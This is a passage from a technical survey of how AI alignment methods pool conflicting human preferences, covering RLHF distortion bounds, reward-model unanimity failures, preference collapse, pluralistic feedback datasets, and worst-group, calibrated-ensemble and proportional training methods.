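This is 1.08 for β = 1 and 5.0 for β = 10. The proof uses a small group with a very strong preference. Suppose there are 100 possible answers and β = 10. About 9 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and the rest at 0. The other 91 percent value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.02. Every pair of answers then splits 50 to 50, so a developer using these comparisons could find the special answer only by luck. Its mean value is 0.091, five times the 0.018 of any other answer.

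Asking each person for a second comparison could reveal the small group, because its members' choices are correlated. But Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to any rule that gives no extra probability to an answer that loses to every other answer by majority. Most respected voting rules meet this condition. Serving a small group with a very strong preference can therefore require a rule that sometimes favors an answer that loses every majority comparison.

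If nothing limits how far training can move the language model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the formula above, which is 25 when β = 10. For very consistent annotators, the distortion is at least about β, twice the unavoidable minimum. Nash learning, which trains directly on win rates instead of scores, achieves that minimum.

Real training also penalizes drift from the original model, and with this penalty RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with β. In the proof, nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer C that the original model almost never gives. Because the penalty discourages C, the trained model must in practice choose between A and B, which annotators rarely compared with each other. A tiny minority loves B, while the large majority mildly likes A and gets nothing from B. The minority sometimes chooses B over C, so B has a slightly better record against C than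 A does. RLHF therefore gives B the higher reward, and most people get an answer that is worthless to them, which shows that errors in aggregation can hurt a majority as well as a minority.

These worst cases concern the mean of the whole population, so a method can do well by that standard and still serve one group badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that gives different groups different answers and achieves the best possible guarantee for every group the developer names in advance. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The ratio for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

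### When everyone agrees and training still gets it wrong

The Borda theorem applies when the reward model can give each answer any score. A real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it calculates scores from features that many answers share. With this restriction, training can violate unanimity, the requirement that if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score. Ge and others proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) for reward models that add up weighted features, as Halpern and colleagues explain.

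Standard preference training can give a negative weight to a quality that everyone likes. In this example, everyone likes accuracy, 80 percent of people also like frankness, and the other 20 percent dislike frankness more than they like accuracy. Everyone chooses consistently. In half of the comparisons, the two answers are equally accurate and one is franker by one unit. The franker answer wins 80 percent of the time, so the Bradley–Terry formula requires a score difference of 1.39, which becomes the weight on frankness. In the other half, one answer is franker by three units and more accurate by one unit. The same 20 percent object to it, so it also wins 80 percent of the time, and its score difference should also be 1.39. Frankness alone already contributes 3 × 1.39 = 4.16, so accuracy must get a weight of −2.77 to fit the data.

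The trained model would then prefer the less accurate of two equally frank answers, which nobody wants. Adding comparisons between such answers, with the more accurate one always preferred, reverses this only if these comparisons make up more than about 5 percent of the data.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, apply the result to AI systems trained on written principles, treating each principle as a voter. An answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another can still get the higher reward. Some reward models that are more flexible than a weighted sum fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, a weighted sum respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the paired answers always differ by the same amount. The example above violates both conditions. A developer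 could therefore reduce the risk by choosing comparisons carefully, but few datasets will come close to meeting these conditions.

### From a small lead to near-certainty

A reward model records how large an answer's lead is. In the example with β = 10, A wins 58 percent of comparisons, so its reward is 0.34 higher than B's. Despite this modest lead, the next stage of training can make the model give A almost every time. In theory, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(k × reward), where k is large when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weak.

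If the original model gives A and B equally often, the trained model produces A 58 percent of the time at k = 1, which matches A's share of the comparisons. This rises to 85 percent at k = 5, 97 percent at k = 10, and 99.9 percent at k = 20. At k = 20, the 42 percent of choices that went to B have almost no effect on what users see, which researchers call preference collapse.

This loss of variety happens after aggregation, so a better reward model would not prevent it. Even if the reward model weighted every annotator's preferences correctly, strong optimization would still give nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring answer. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model preserves more variety, but also more of that model's bad answers.

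### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning as a way to detect hidden disagreement. Instead of one score, the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that answer a beats answer b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

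where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so the distribution can have any shape.

The method can detect some disagreement without knowing who made each choice, because polarizing answers have an unusual pattern of wins and losses. If half of the annotators value an answer at 10 and half at 0, it wins half of its comparisons against any answer that everyone values between 0 and 10. An answer that everyone values at 5 has the same mean, but it always beats answers that everyone values at 4 and always loses to answers that everyone values at 6.

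Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward model's data did not include which instruction applied to which comparison. The test measured how much of the variation in scores depended on the answers themselves rather than on hidden differences between judgments. In the version that models scores with a normal distribution, this share was 89 percent for the helpfulness data, 77 percent for the harmlessness data and 53 percent for the two combined. The lower share for the combined data shows that the method detected the conflict between the two instructions.

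They then used the spread to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1 percent of these prompts. The version with evenly spaced scores preferred it for 32.1 percent when it ranked answers by their mean score. The rate fell to 13.4 percent when it ranked them by the first percentile of their predicted scores, a very pessimistic estimate. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model.

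The conflict in this test came from two sets of instructions, not from people with different values, so the results are only indirect evidence about moral or political disagreement. The formula also treats an annotator's opinions of two answers as independent. When annotators compare two versions of a polarizing answer, nearly everyone will choose the one that is slightly better written, whether they love or hate the content, but the formula predicts an almost even split.

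Ranking by a low percentile can also work against a minority. Suppose that information about the Pell Grant is worth −0.1 to 80 percent of students and 10 to the other 20 percent. A normal distribution with the same mean (1.92) and standard deviation (4.04) has a first percentile of −7.5, so the information looks very harmful, although no student loses more than 0.1. The version with evenly spaced scores can avoid this error because it can represent a lopsided distribution.

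Shirali and colleagues later proved that the usual kinds of estimator cannot reliably recover the variance of people's preferences between two answers from anonymous single comparisons. A spread predicted from such data therefore depends partly on the model's assumptions, and it is safer to treat it as a reason to look more closely than as a measurement. They also showed that pairs of comparisons by the same person are enough to estimate the variance, and they used this estimate to correct a common training method. In a small simulation, the correction moved the policy toward the one with the highest mean value.

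Ge and colleagues choose answers by risk-adjusted welfare, which is the mean value minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Two comparisons per person are enough to calculate it. With a multiple of 1, answer A from the intensity example scores 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 and B scores 0.92 − 0.04 = 0.88, so the minority's preferred answer wins. The grant information scores 1.92 − 4.04 = −2.12 and loses to saying nothing, which scores 0. The standard deviation is large for both answer A and the grant information because a minority differs sharply from everyone else, and the formula applies the same penalty whether the answer would harm that minority or benefit it.

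## How much real disagreement does human feedback contain, and what is lost by pooling it?

Researchers cannot measure how much annotators disagree from anonymous single comparisons, so they have to record who made each judgment. Several public datasets now do this. These datasets provide strong evidence that people want different things from AI systems, but part of the apparent disagreement comes from people who would answer differently if asked again.

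### Datasets with identifiable annotators

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants first described their background and what they wanted from AI. Most then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something connected to their values, and two about a topic that people around them disagree on. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. The scores capture some of the strength of a preference, which a choice between two answers leaves out, but two people who like an answer equally may score it differently.

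PRISM participants wrote their own messages, so two people rarely judged the same answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset, in which at least ten people chose among the same four answers for each of 2,582 prompts. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, which makes individual value weights easier to estimate. Annotators also explained 44 percent of their choices in writing.

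For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans each rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. They deliberately selected many borderline prompts, so the dataset overstates how often people disagree about ordinary requests.

| Dataset | People | Judgments | People judging the same item | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 68,371 rated answers | Usually one | People who don't speak English or do online crowdwork |
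| Community Alignment | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons | Ten or more for 2,582 prompts | Everyone outside those five countries |
| PluriHarms | 100 in the US | 15,000 ratings | 100 | Everyone outside the US |

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited participants separately in 33 countries and matched the British and American samples to census data, but the participants as a whole are still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

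### What people ask for

In PRISM's American sample, the most popular model won only 45 percent of the opening rounds it took part in. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. But the figure is weaker evidence of conflict between people than it seems, because people with identical tastes could also produce it if the model answered better on some topics than on others.

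In the survey, participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of about 15. They disagreed about how much value alignment matters, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

Participants also wrote instructions for an ideal AI model in their own words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorts these texts by the values they mention. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of them, and no other value came up in more than a quarter. People may still hold values they didn't mention, since the texts average 40 words and someone who leaves out politeness may take it for granted.

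Feedback contains real conflict when some people request what others explicitly refuse. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found such conflict over guardrails, the restrictions on what a model will say, and over how human a model should seem. They also found that participants meant different things by "truthfulness". Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to include unpopular views. If one answer about a diet reports the medical consensus and another adds the arguments of that consensus's critics, two annotators who both want the truth could pick different answers, and the comparison would not show why.

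The classification is uncertain. Two people independently coded a tenth of the texts, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Zhang and colleagues measured differences in values on a larger scale by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a difficult conversation, and chose among four answers. Most sets contained answers that leaned toward opposite ends of one of two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to one on self-expression.

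Every country had people in all four quadrants of the resulting map, and the five maps looked much alike. But most people scored near the middle, and some of the spread must be sampling variance, because each person's score on a dimension is the average of their choices on about seven prompts, with each choice worth 0, 0.5 or 1. People who picked at random would also score near the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Comparing each person's choices on half of the prompts with their choices on the other half would show how much of the spread reflects lasting differences.

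### Would people give the same answer again?

Two equally consistent people with the same view will disagree with each other as often as either would change their own answer if asked again. If annotators reverse 20 percent of their choices, then disagreement between annotators on 20 percent of items is no evidence that their values differ, and only disagreement above that rate needs another explanation. The kidney research repeated its cases, so it provides a baseline reversal rate for moral choices.

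The evidence on judgments of AI answers is more limited. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. Ten people are too few to reliably estimate how often people reverse their choices, but it makes sense that weak preferences are easily reversed.

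Even careful people can rate the same thing differently the second time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar two AI answers were. They gave the top score to 46 of 48 pairs of identical answers, so they were paying attention. But when they saw other pairs a second time, they gave the same rating for overall similarity in only 16 of 24 cases.

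Inconsistency in people's ratings can inflate counts of disagreement. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had an average of 3.1 people rate each of 1,761 AI answers on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. Ratings differed in 85 percent of cases, counting "agree" and "strongly agree" as different. If these annotators were as consistent as those who judged similarity, and each wavered between two neighboring ratings, three people with identical views would still give differing ratings half the time. The 85 percent figure therefore greatly overstates real disagreement, though the gap between 50 and 85 percent leaves plenty of room for it.

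PluriHarms offers indirect evidence that much of the disagreement is systematic. Li and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-4.1, 100 of a person's harm ratings and had it predict the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it was given the group's mean ratings instead, which was hardly better than the 26.3 with no examples. If people's ratings differed only by chance, a person's own ratings would have predicted their other ratings no better than the group's means did.

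The improvement from personalization doesn't show that people rank harms differently, because some may give higher ratings to everything. In *PEBS*, differences in how high people rate overall accounted for most of the improvement. Ratings from a single round also don't show whether a person would hold the same views months later.

#### When averaging is the right response

If annotators share a view and report it with independent errors, averaging three reports cuts the error variance to a third. The differences between their reports are then only mistakes, and keeping each report as a separate perspective would preserve them. Some errors are also easy to find without comparing annotators. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of the people they recruited because they failed attention checks, finished too fast or gave every quality the same rating.

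These checks assess how a person worked. Removing annotators because they often disagree with the majority is much riskier, since it treats a careful dissenter like someone who clicked at random. Asking many annotators a few questions more than once would be a safer way to decide which disagreement to average away, because it shows how much to expect from people's own inconsistency.

### Why annotators diverge

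Differences in style explained only 6 percent of the variation in PRISM's scores. Longer answers and answers that ended in a question scored somewhat higher. Refusals scored lower, as did disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", though by a smaller amount. The other 94 percent can't all be attributed to differences in values, because it also includes the effects of factual quality, topic, individual rating habits and noise.

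Annotators may also judge different qualities of the same answer. In Ali and colleagues' study, 21 percent of the answers that participants rated as emotionally aware were also rated as toxic, and 34 percent as stereotyped. An annotator's overall verdict on such an answer depends on which quality they consider more important. Separate ratings for each quality would reveal this, but in an overall comparison the disagreement would look like a mere difference in taste.

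An unclear situation can have the same effect. One of the prompts with widely varying ratings in PluriHarms asks which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. An annotator who pictures a researcher asking may consider it harmless, while one who pictures a person in crisis may consider it dangerous. They could share all their values and still give ratings 60 points apart. Adding a sentence about who is asking would resolve this disagreement, but not a disagreement about what to tell the researcher.

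Features of the prompts, such as the kind of harm and the values at stake, explained 27 percent of the variation in ratings. Annotators largely shared a tendency to react most strongly to direct, physical dangers, such as harm to children, and less strongly to social or psychological harm. They disagreed more about prompts of intermediate to fairly high harmfulness than about clearly harmless ones.

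### Groups or individuals?

Demographic categories capture some differences, but most of the disagreement lies within groups. In PluriHarms, annotators' recorded traits, which included empathy and moral values as well as age, gender, education and politics, explained about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent when the model included trait interactions. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, while annotators who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. Li and colleagues note that traits could never have explained much of the variation, because most of it comes from the prompts. Still, using a person's own ratings improved predictions considerably, which suggests that many stable differences are individual. *PEBS* likewise found that demographics explained little of the difference in how PRISM participants used the rating scale.

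Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44 percent higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. Both figures are easy to misread because they are differences in odds. If 40 percent of women rated an answer toxic, the study's statistical model would predict that about 35 percent of men would.

Members of the same group also disagreed a lot with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Inconsistent answers also lower these figures, but the disagreement is still too large to treat any of the groups as having a single preference vector.

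Nationality mattered little in Zhang and colleagues' survey, although countries clearly differed in the Moral Machine data. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because their prompts were everyday and nonpolitical. The dimensions they used come from questions about topics like religion, abortion and national pride, on which countries differ much more. Whether a group label is informative therefore depends on the question, so a developer cannot assume that a label which predicts little about people's preferences for travel tips is also uninformative about their views on abortion.

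A factor that explains a small share of the variation in ratings can also have visible effects on a group. If membership in one of two equally large groups explains 2 percent of the variation in a rating, the group means are about 0.29 standard deviations apart. A random member of the higher-rating group would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group only 58 percent of the time, so group membership is a poor guide to an individual's rating. But this gap could easily change which of two close answers wins, and it would shift ratings in the same direction on every similar question.

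### Losses before pooling

Some preferences are missing before judgments are pooled, because annotators never had a chance to express them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If a model offers four secular replies, a religious annotator has to pick one, and the dataset records a preference for a secular answer.

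Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models on the prompts from their survey. Nearly all of the models' English answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values, but only 41 percent of the people surveyed leaned that way. When a model generated four answers independently, at least one was traditional only 15 percent of the time on average.

To get more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", and the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 percent. They then trained models to favor particular values, using a language model to pick the preferred answers. When trained on independently generated answers, the models beat the originals barely more often than chance. When trained on the more varied answers, they won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. This shows that variety makes preferences easier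 to learn, but because the same language model picked the training answers and judged the results, it doesn't show that real users would be more satisfied.

For a minority, having no suitable answer to choose is worse than being outvoted. An 80 to 20 vote at least records the 20 dissenting votes, but when no answer suits the minority, even a method that keeps every annotator's choices separate will learn the wrong preferences.

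### What a single winner leaves out

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a developer keeps only the most accepted answer to each prompt. Twenty Malaysians took part, including members of the Malay, Chinese, Indian and several indigenous communities. The study used 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work, each with three answers. For each prompt, three participants marked every answer as acceptable or not and gave a reason, rather than picking a favorite.

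For 85 of the prompts (79 percent), at least two answers each had the support of two or more judges, so keeping only one would discard an answer that a majority accepted. For a prompt about the use of Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted a practical answer about business communication, and two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and company norms.

The high acceptance rate is enough to explain why 79 percent of prompts had two or more answers with majority support, so that figure is weak evidence of several coexisting viewpoints. Judges accepted 65 percent of all answers. If each judge had accepted every answer with a 65 percent chance, regardless of its content, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. On 21 percent of prompts, at least two answers were accepted by all three judges, compared with 18 percent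 under the same random process. The judges' written reasons are better evidence that they saw merit in different approaches.

The discarded answers also had majority support, so they were not minority views. Discarding one of them does not hurt people who were equally happy with the winner. In all four examples that Chua and colleagues present, every judge accepted the winning answer. The study does show that forcing people to choose one answer hides how often they would accept several. Participants accepted more than one answer in 70 percent of their judgments. That information is more useful than a list of favorites to a developer looking for an answer that a minority would accept.

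### Does keeping disagreement produce a better model?

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement by training models on the same set of toxicity ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to gender-related prompts. A model without safety training had written the answers, so many were offensive. They then fine-tuned seven small and medium-sized models with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 1.

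| How the training data handled disagreement | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did (0.242 versus 0.158). Ali and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreement contains information about safety, which majority voting can lose. Suppose two people strongly disagree that an answer is toxic and a third strongly agrees, giving ratings of 1, 1 and 5. The majority rating is 1, which omits the third person's view. The average is 2.3, which rounds to 2, so the training data still slightly reflect that view.

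But averaging is also a form of pooling, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating, so the experiment is evidence against majority voting, not against pooling in general. Majority voting was hardly better than using one person's rating, probably because about three people chose among five options. Often no rating had a majority, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random.

The amount of training data also differed. Keeping every rating produced more training pairs, and keeping only unanimous cases left very few, which may explain much of the poor result in the last row. Data volume explains the gap between averaging and majority voting less convincingly, because both methods reduce each answer's ratings to a single rating.

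The toxicity score measures how closely a model meets GPT-4o-mini's standard, which agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time in a check of 50 answers. It doesn't measure whether the annotators who dissented would prefer the new model, so lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean better representation. If a minority considered blunt jokes harmless and GPT-4o-mini considered them toxic, a method that served this minority better would get a worse score.

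In a separate experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on the ratings of one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. That is less than half the 0.084 gap between keeping every rating and majority voting, so the handling of disagreement changed the models more than the choice of group. The sample included few conservatives or gender minorities and only 46 people over 60, so the study provides little evidence about how any of the methods would treat these groups.

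Kirk and colleagues used PRISM data to simulate panels of participants that each chose one model for everybody, then checked how much different groups liked the result. Models chosen by panels of 100 white Americans served the whole American sample at least as well on average as those chosen by representative panels of the same size, but non-white participants were worse off than under the representative panels' choices.

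## Can training keep several sets of preferences instead of one?

Even a representative panel still chooses one model for everyone. A developer can instead train several reward models that disagree, then decide separately whether and how to combine them. This makes the aggregation rule explicit, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the links between such methods and social choice theory as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

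The methods can produce opposite policies from the same preferences. In the earlier example about intensity, 80 percent of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while 20 percent value A at 0 and B at 1. The table shows what each method would do if everyone always chose the answer they value more and training worked perfectly.

| Method | Share of answers that are A | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Mean value |
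|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the worst-off group with one fixed answer | 0% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Serve the worst-off group with a mixture of answers | 9% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Match the population's shares | 80% | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Find a policy that no other policy beats | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Let a representative jury vote | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Give each person their favorite | 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

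A proportional assistant and a personalized one both give answer A 80 percent of the time. But the proportional assistant picks each person's answer at random, so members of the minority get the answer that is worthless to them four times out of five.

### Serving the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the egalitarian principle that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. The developer decides how many groups to look for and gives each one its own reward model. The algorithm assigns every annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its annotators' choices, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. It then trains a single policy. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual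 penalty for drifting from the original model.

Their first experiment was the film-review test that Mukherjee and colleagues later repeated, in which 80 percent of simulated annotators preferred positive reviews and 20 percent preferred short ones. GPT-2, a small language model, wrote positive but long reviews when trained on a single pooled reward, and positive, short reviews with worst-off training. The second result satisfied both groups, but only because a review can be both positive and short, whereas with answers A and B any gain for one group is a loss for the other.

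In another experiment, GPT-4 played two groups of annotators with different tastes. A single reward model predicted 70 percent of one group's choices when the groups were equal in size, but only 42 percent, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times as large. After worst-off training, a larger model, Tulu2-7B, beat its original version 57.5 percent of the time by one group's standard and 60 percent by the other's. Single-reward training on the ten-to-one data gave 55 and 45 percent. Part of that gap may come from the group sizes, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe equal groups for the worst-off method. Single-reward training on equal groups gave 56 and 52 percent, and with 50 test questions, differences of this size could be partly chance.

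#### Zero points and tiny groups

If a policy gives answer A with probability p, the majority gets 0.9 + 0.1p and the minority gets 1 − p. These are equal when p is 1/11, the 9 percent in the table. The mixture contains some A because the majority would be the worst-off group if everyone always got B.

This calculation compares one group's values with another's, but the Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between a group's own scores. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores would not change its predicted choices, but could stop that group from counting as the worst off. The developer therefore has to choose a zero point for each group. The best mixture contains 50 percent A if zero is the group's average score for the two answers, and 91 percent A if zero is the score of the answer the group likes less. Depending on the zero points chosen, a rule meant to protect the worst off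 can give nearly all its answers to either side, and annotators' choices cannot determine which zero points are right.

The rule also ignores group size. *MPO* (2025) relates it to training on a weighted average of the groups' rewards, using the weights that make the result worst. A tiny group can therefore control the policy. Suppose another 1 percent of people value A at only 0.5 and B at 0.4. The best mixture then contains 55 percent A instead of 9 percent. The new group gains about 0.05, while the 20 percent minority loses 0.45.

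This happens only if the new group has its own reward model. If the clustering put the group's members with the majority, who also prefer A, the members' low scores would hardly matter. Choosing the number of groups is therefore a decision about how to aggregate preferences, although it looks like a technical choice.

A developer can soften the worst-off rule so that group size also has some influence. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) does this at an earlier stage, when deciding whose feedback to collect on a fixed budget. A parameter in its welfare formula sets how much priority goes to people who are doing badly. The developer can also give chosen groups extra weight, but at the most egalitarian settings these weights stop mattering and the formula becomes the worst-off rule.

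Small groups also supply less data, and Mukherjee and colleagues addressed this by learning shared features from everyone. They proved that the resulting error shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, not just the group's own part. But the algorithm must also identify the worst-off group, which gets much harder when groups are nearly tied. Halving the difference between groups, by their measure, multiplies the extra data required by about 16.

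### Matching the population's shares

Dividing annotators into groups assumes that people who agree on one topic will also agree on others. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption. Its method requires several annotators to judge each pair of answers, but it doesn't require a record of who made which judgment.

Their method trains an ensemble, which is a set of weighted reward models. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one answer equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For example, if 80% of annotators prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B, a reward model that prefers A could have a weight of 0.8 and one that prefers B a weight of 0.2.

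A perfectly calibrated ensemble always exists, because it could include a separate reward model for each annotator. However, Halpern and colleagues proved that finding one from the vote shares is computationally intractable, even for a single question. An approximate ensemble can be small, because a small random sample of annotators can estimate the vote shares, as in an opinion poll. If a developer could draw k annotators at random and use their true reward functions, the expected squared error in any vote share would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward functions, the typical error would be at most 10 percentage points, however large the population.

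Since nobody observes those reward functions, the practical procedure builds the ensemble one reward model at a time. The first model fits the vote shares as well as it can. Each new one fits the remaining errors, and the procedure then recalculates all the weights.

On four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward models matched vote shares on new questions better than any single reward model could if its preferred answer were assigned 100% of the vote. For a pair with an 80/20 split, that 100/0 prediction has a squared error of 0.04. This is a weak baseline, because a single reward model can predict an 80/20 split under the Bradley–Terry formula with a score difference of 1.39. The ensemble's main advantage comes in the next stage of training, where each member can be used to train its own policy, whereas strong optimization of a single reward would nearly eliminate the less popular answer.

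#### What a vote share can hide

A calibrated ensemble reproduces vote shares, whatever caused the votes. If annotators choose with the consistency β = 10 from the earlier example, A wins only 58 percent of comparisons, because members of the majority often pick B by mistake or out of indifference. The ensemble would then give 42 percent of its weight to reward models that prefer B, although only 20 percent of people prefer B. This error favors the minority, but it would favor the majority if the majority had the strong preference.

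Halpern and colleagues also worry that an ensemble might include reward models that most people would find objectionable. They show how to remove these outliers with limited loss of accuracy. To identify them, they measure how often each reward model disagrees with a random annotator and compare this with the lowest rate that any reward model could achieve.

The same test can exclude an ordinary minority's reward model. With A and B, the majority's reward model disagrees with 20 percent of annotators and the minority's with 80 percent, which is four times the lowest possible rate. In a perfectly calibrated ensemble, a cutoff at three times the lowest rate would therefore exclude the minority's model. The test is more lenient for less accurate ensembles, but it measures only how unusual a reward model is, so it cannot distinguish a harmful view from an unpopular one.

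A developer can use the finished ensemble in three ways, one for each kind of pluralism. The assistant can show several policies' answers or merge them into a single answer, let the user pick a policy, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. Only the random draw gives the proportional result in the table. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these for highly contested or sensitive questions.

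#### Proportions from totals alone

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* aims for a policy that gives each answer in proportion to the number of people who rank it first. Random dictatorship would achieve this exactly, but it requires knowing people's favorites, which totals of pairwise comparisons don't reveal.

The totals do set an upper limit on the share of people who rank an answer first. Those people will choose it over every rival, so their share cannot exceed the lowest share of votes it gets in any head-to-head comparison. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to this limit.

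In the earlier business-plan example, 60 percent of annotators ranked the frank answer first, the balanced one second and the gentle one last, while 40 percent ranked the balanced answer first, the gentle one second and the frank one last. The worst head-to-head result is 60 percent for the frank answer, 40 percent for the balanced answer and zero for the gentle answer. The policy therefore gives frank answers 60 percent of the time and balanced ones 40 percent, exactly matching the sizes of the two groups. When there are only two answers, the policy always matches the group sizes exactly.

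The limits can also add up to more than 100 percent. If half the population ranked the answers frank, balanced, gentle and the other half ranked them in reverse, every comparison would split 50 to 50. Each answer would then get a third of the probability, although nobody ranks the balanced one first. With M possible answers, no method that uses only the comparison totals can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share, which is 20 percent for ten answers.

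The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. The group can raise its favorite's probability to at most halfway between its true share and 100 percent. This is a weak guarantee, since the limit for a 20 percent minority is 60 percent, but the limit is often lower in practice.

Proportionality conflicts with majority rule because no policy can give every group's favorite some probability and also always choose an answer that beats all others by majority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* therefore includes a setting that gradually shifts the policy from proportional shares toward the majority's choice. In the example of A and B, raising this setting from 0 to 1 increases A's share from 80 to 88 percent, and raising it to 5 increases the share to 99 percent.

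An experiment with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films measured the trade-off between standard RLHF and a proportional policy. People preferred RLHF's picks to a random film in 78 percent of comparisons, but RLHF gave some people's favorites no chance of being picked. People preferred the proportional policy's picks to a random film in only 60 percent of comparisons, but the policy gave every film at least 49 percent of its proportional share.

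The results for language models were weaker. In a test with ten possible answers about favorite colors, the worst-served color got 9 percent of its proportional share under the proportional method, compared with zero under direct preference optimization. In a test with different preferences for how expert an answer should sound, the two methods were almost the same, at 14 percent for the proportional method and 13 percent for direct preference optimization.

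Random variation is harmless or even welcome when people ask for story ideas, but it is much harder to defend when they ask for medical advice. If 20 percent of annotators wrongly believe that two medicines are safe to take together, a policy that gives each answer as often as annotators hold it will repeat the error a fifth of the time when people ask about those medicines.

### Policies that no other policy beats

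Nash learning from human feedback directly uses the probability that people prefer one answer to another, instead of a reward model. It looks for a policy whose answers a random annotator would prefer at least half the time, on average, to any other policy's answers to the same questions. In practice, the model learns by competing against versions of itself.

For one question with a fixed list of answers, the solution is known in voting theory as a maximal lottery. If one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it, as Halpern and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey. A therefore wins every time in the 80/20 case, and would also win every time with 51 percent of the votes.

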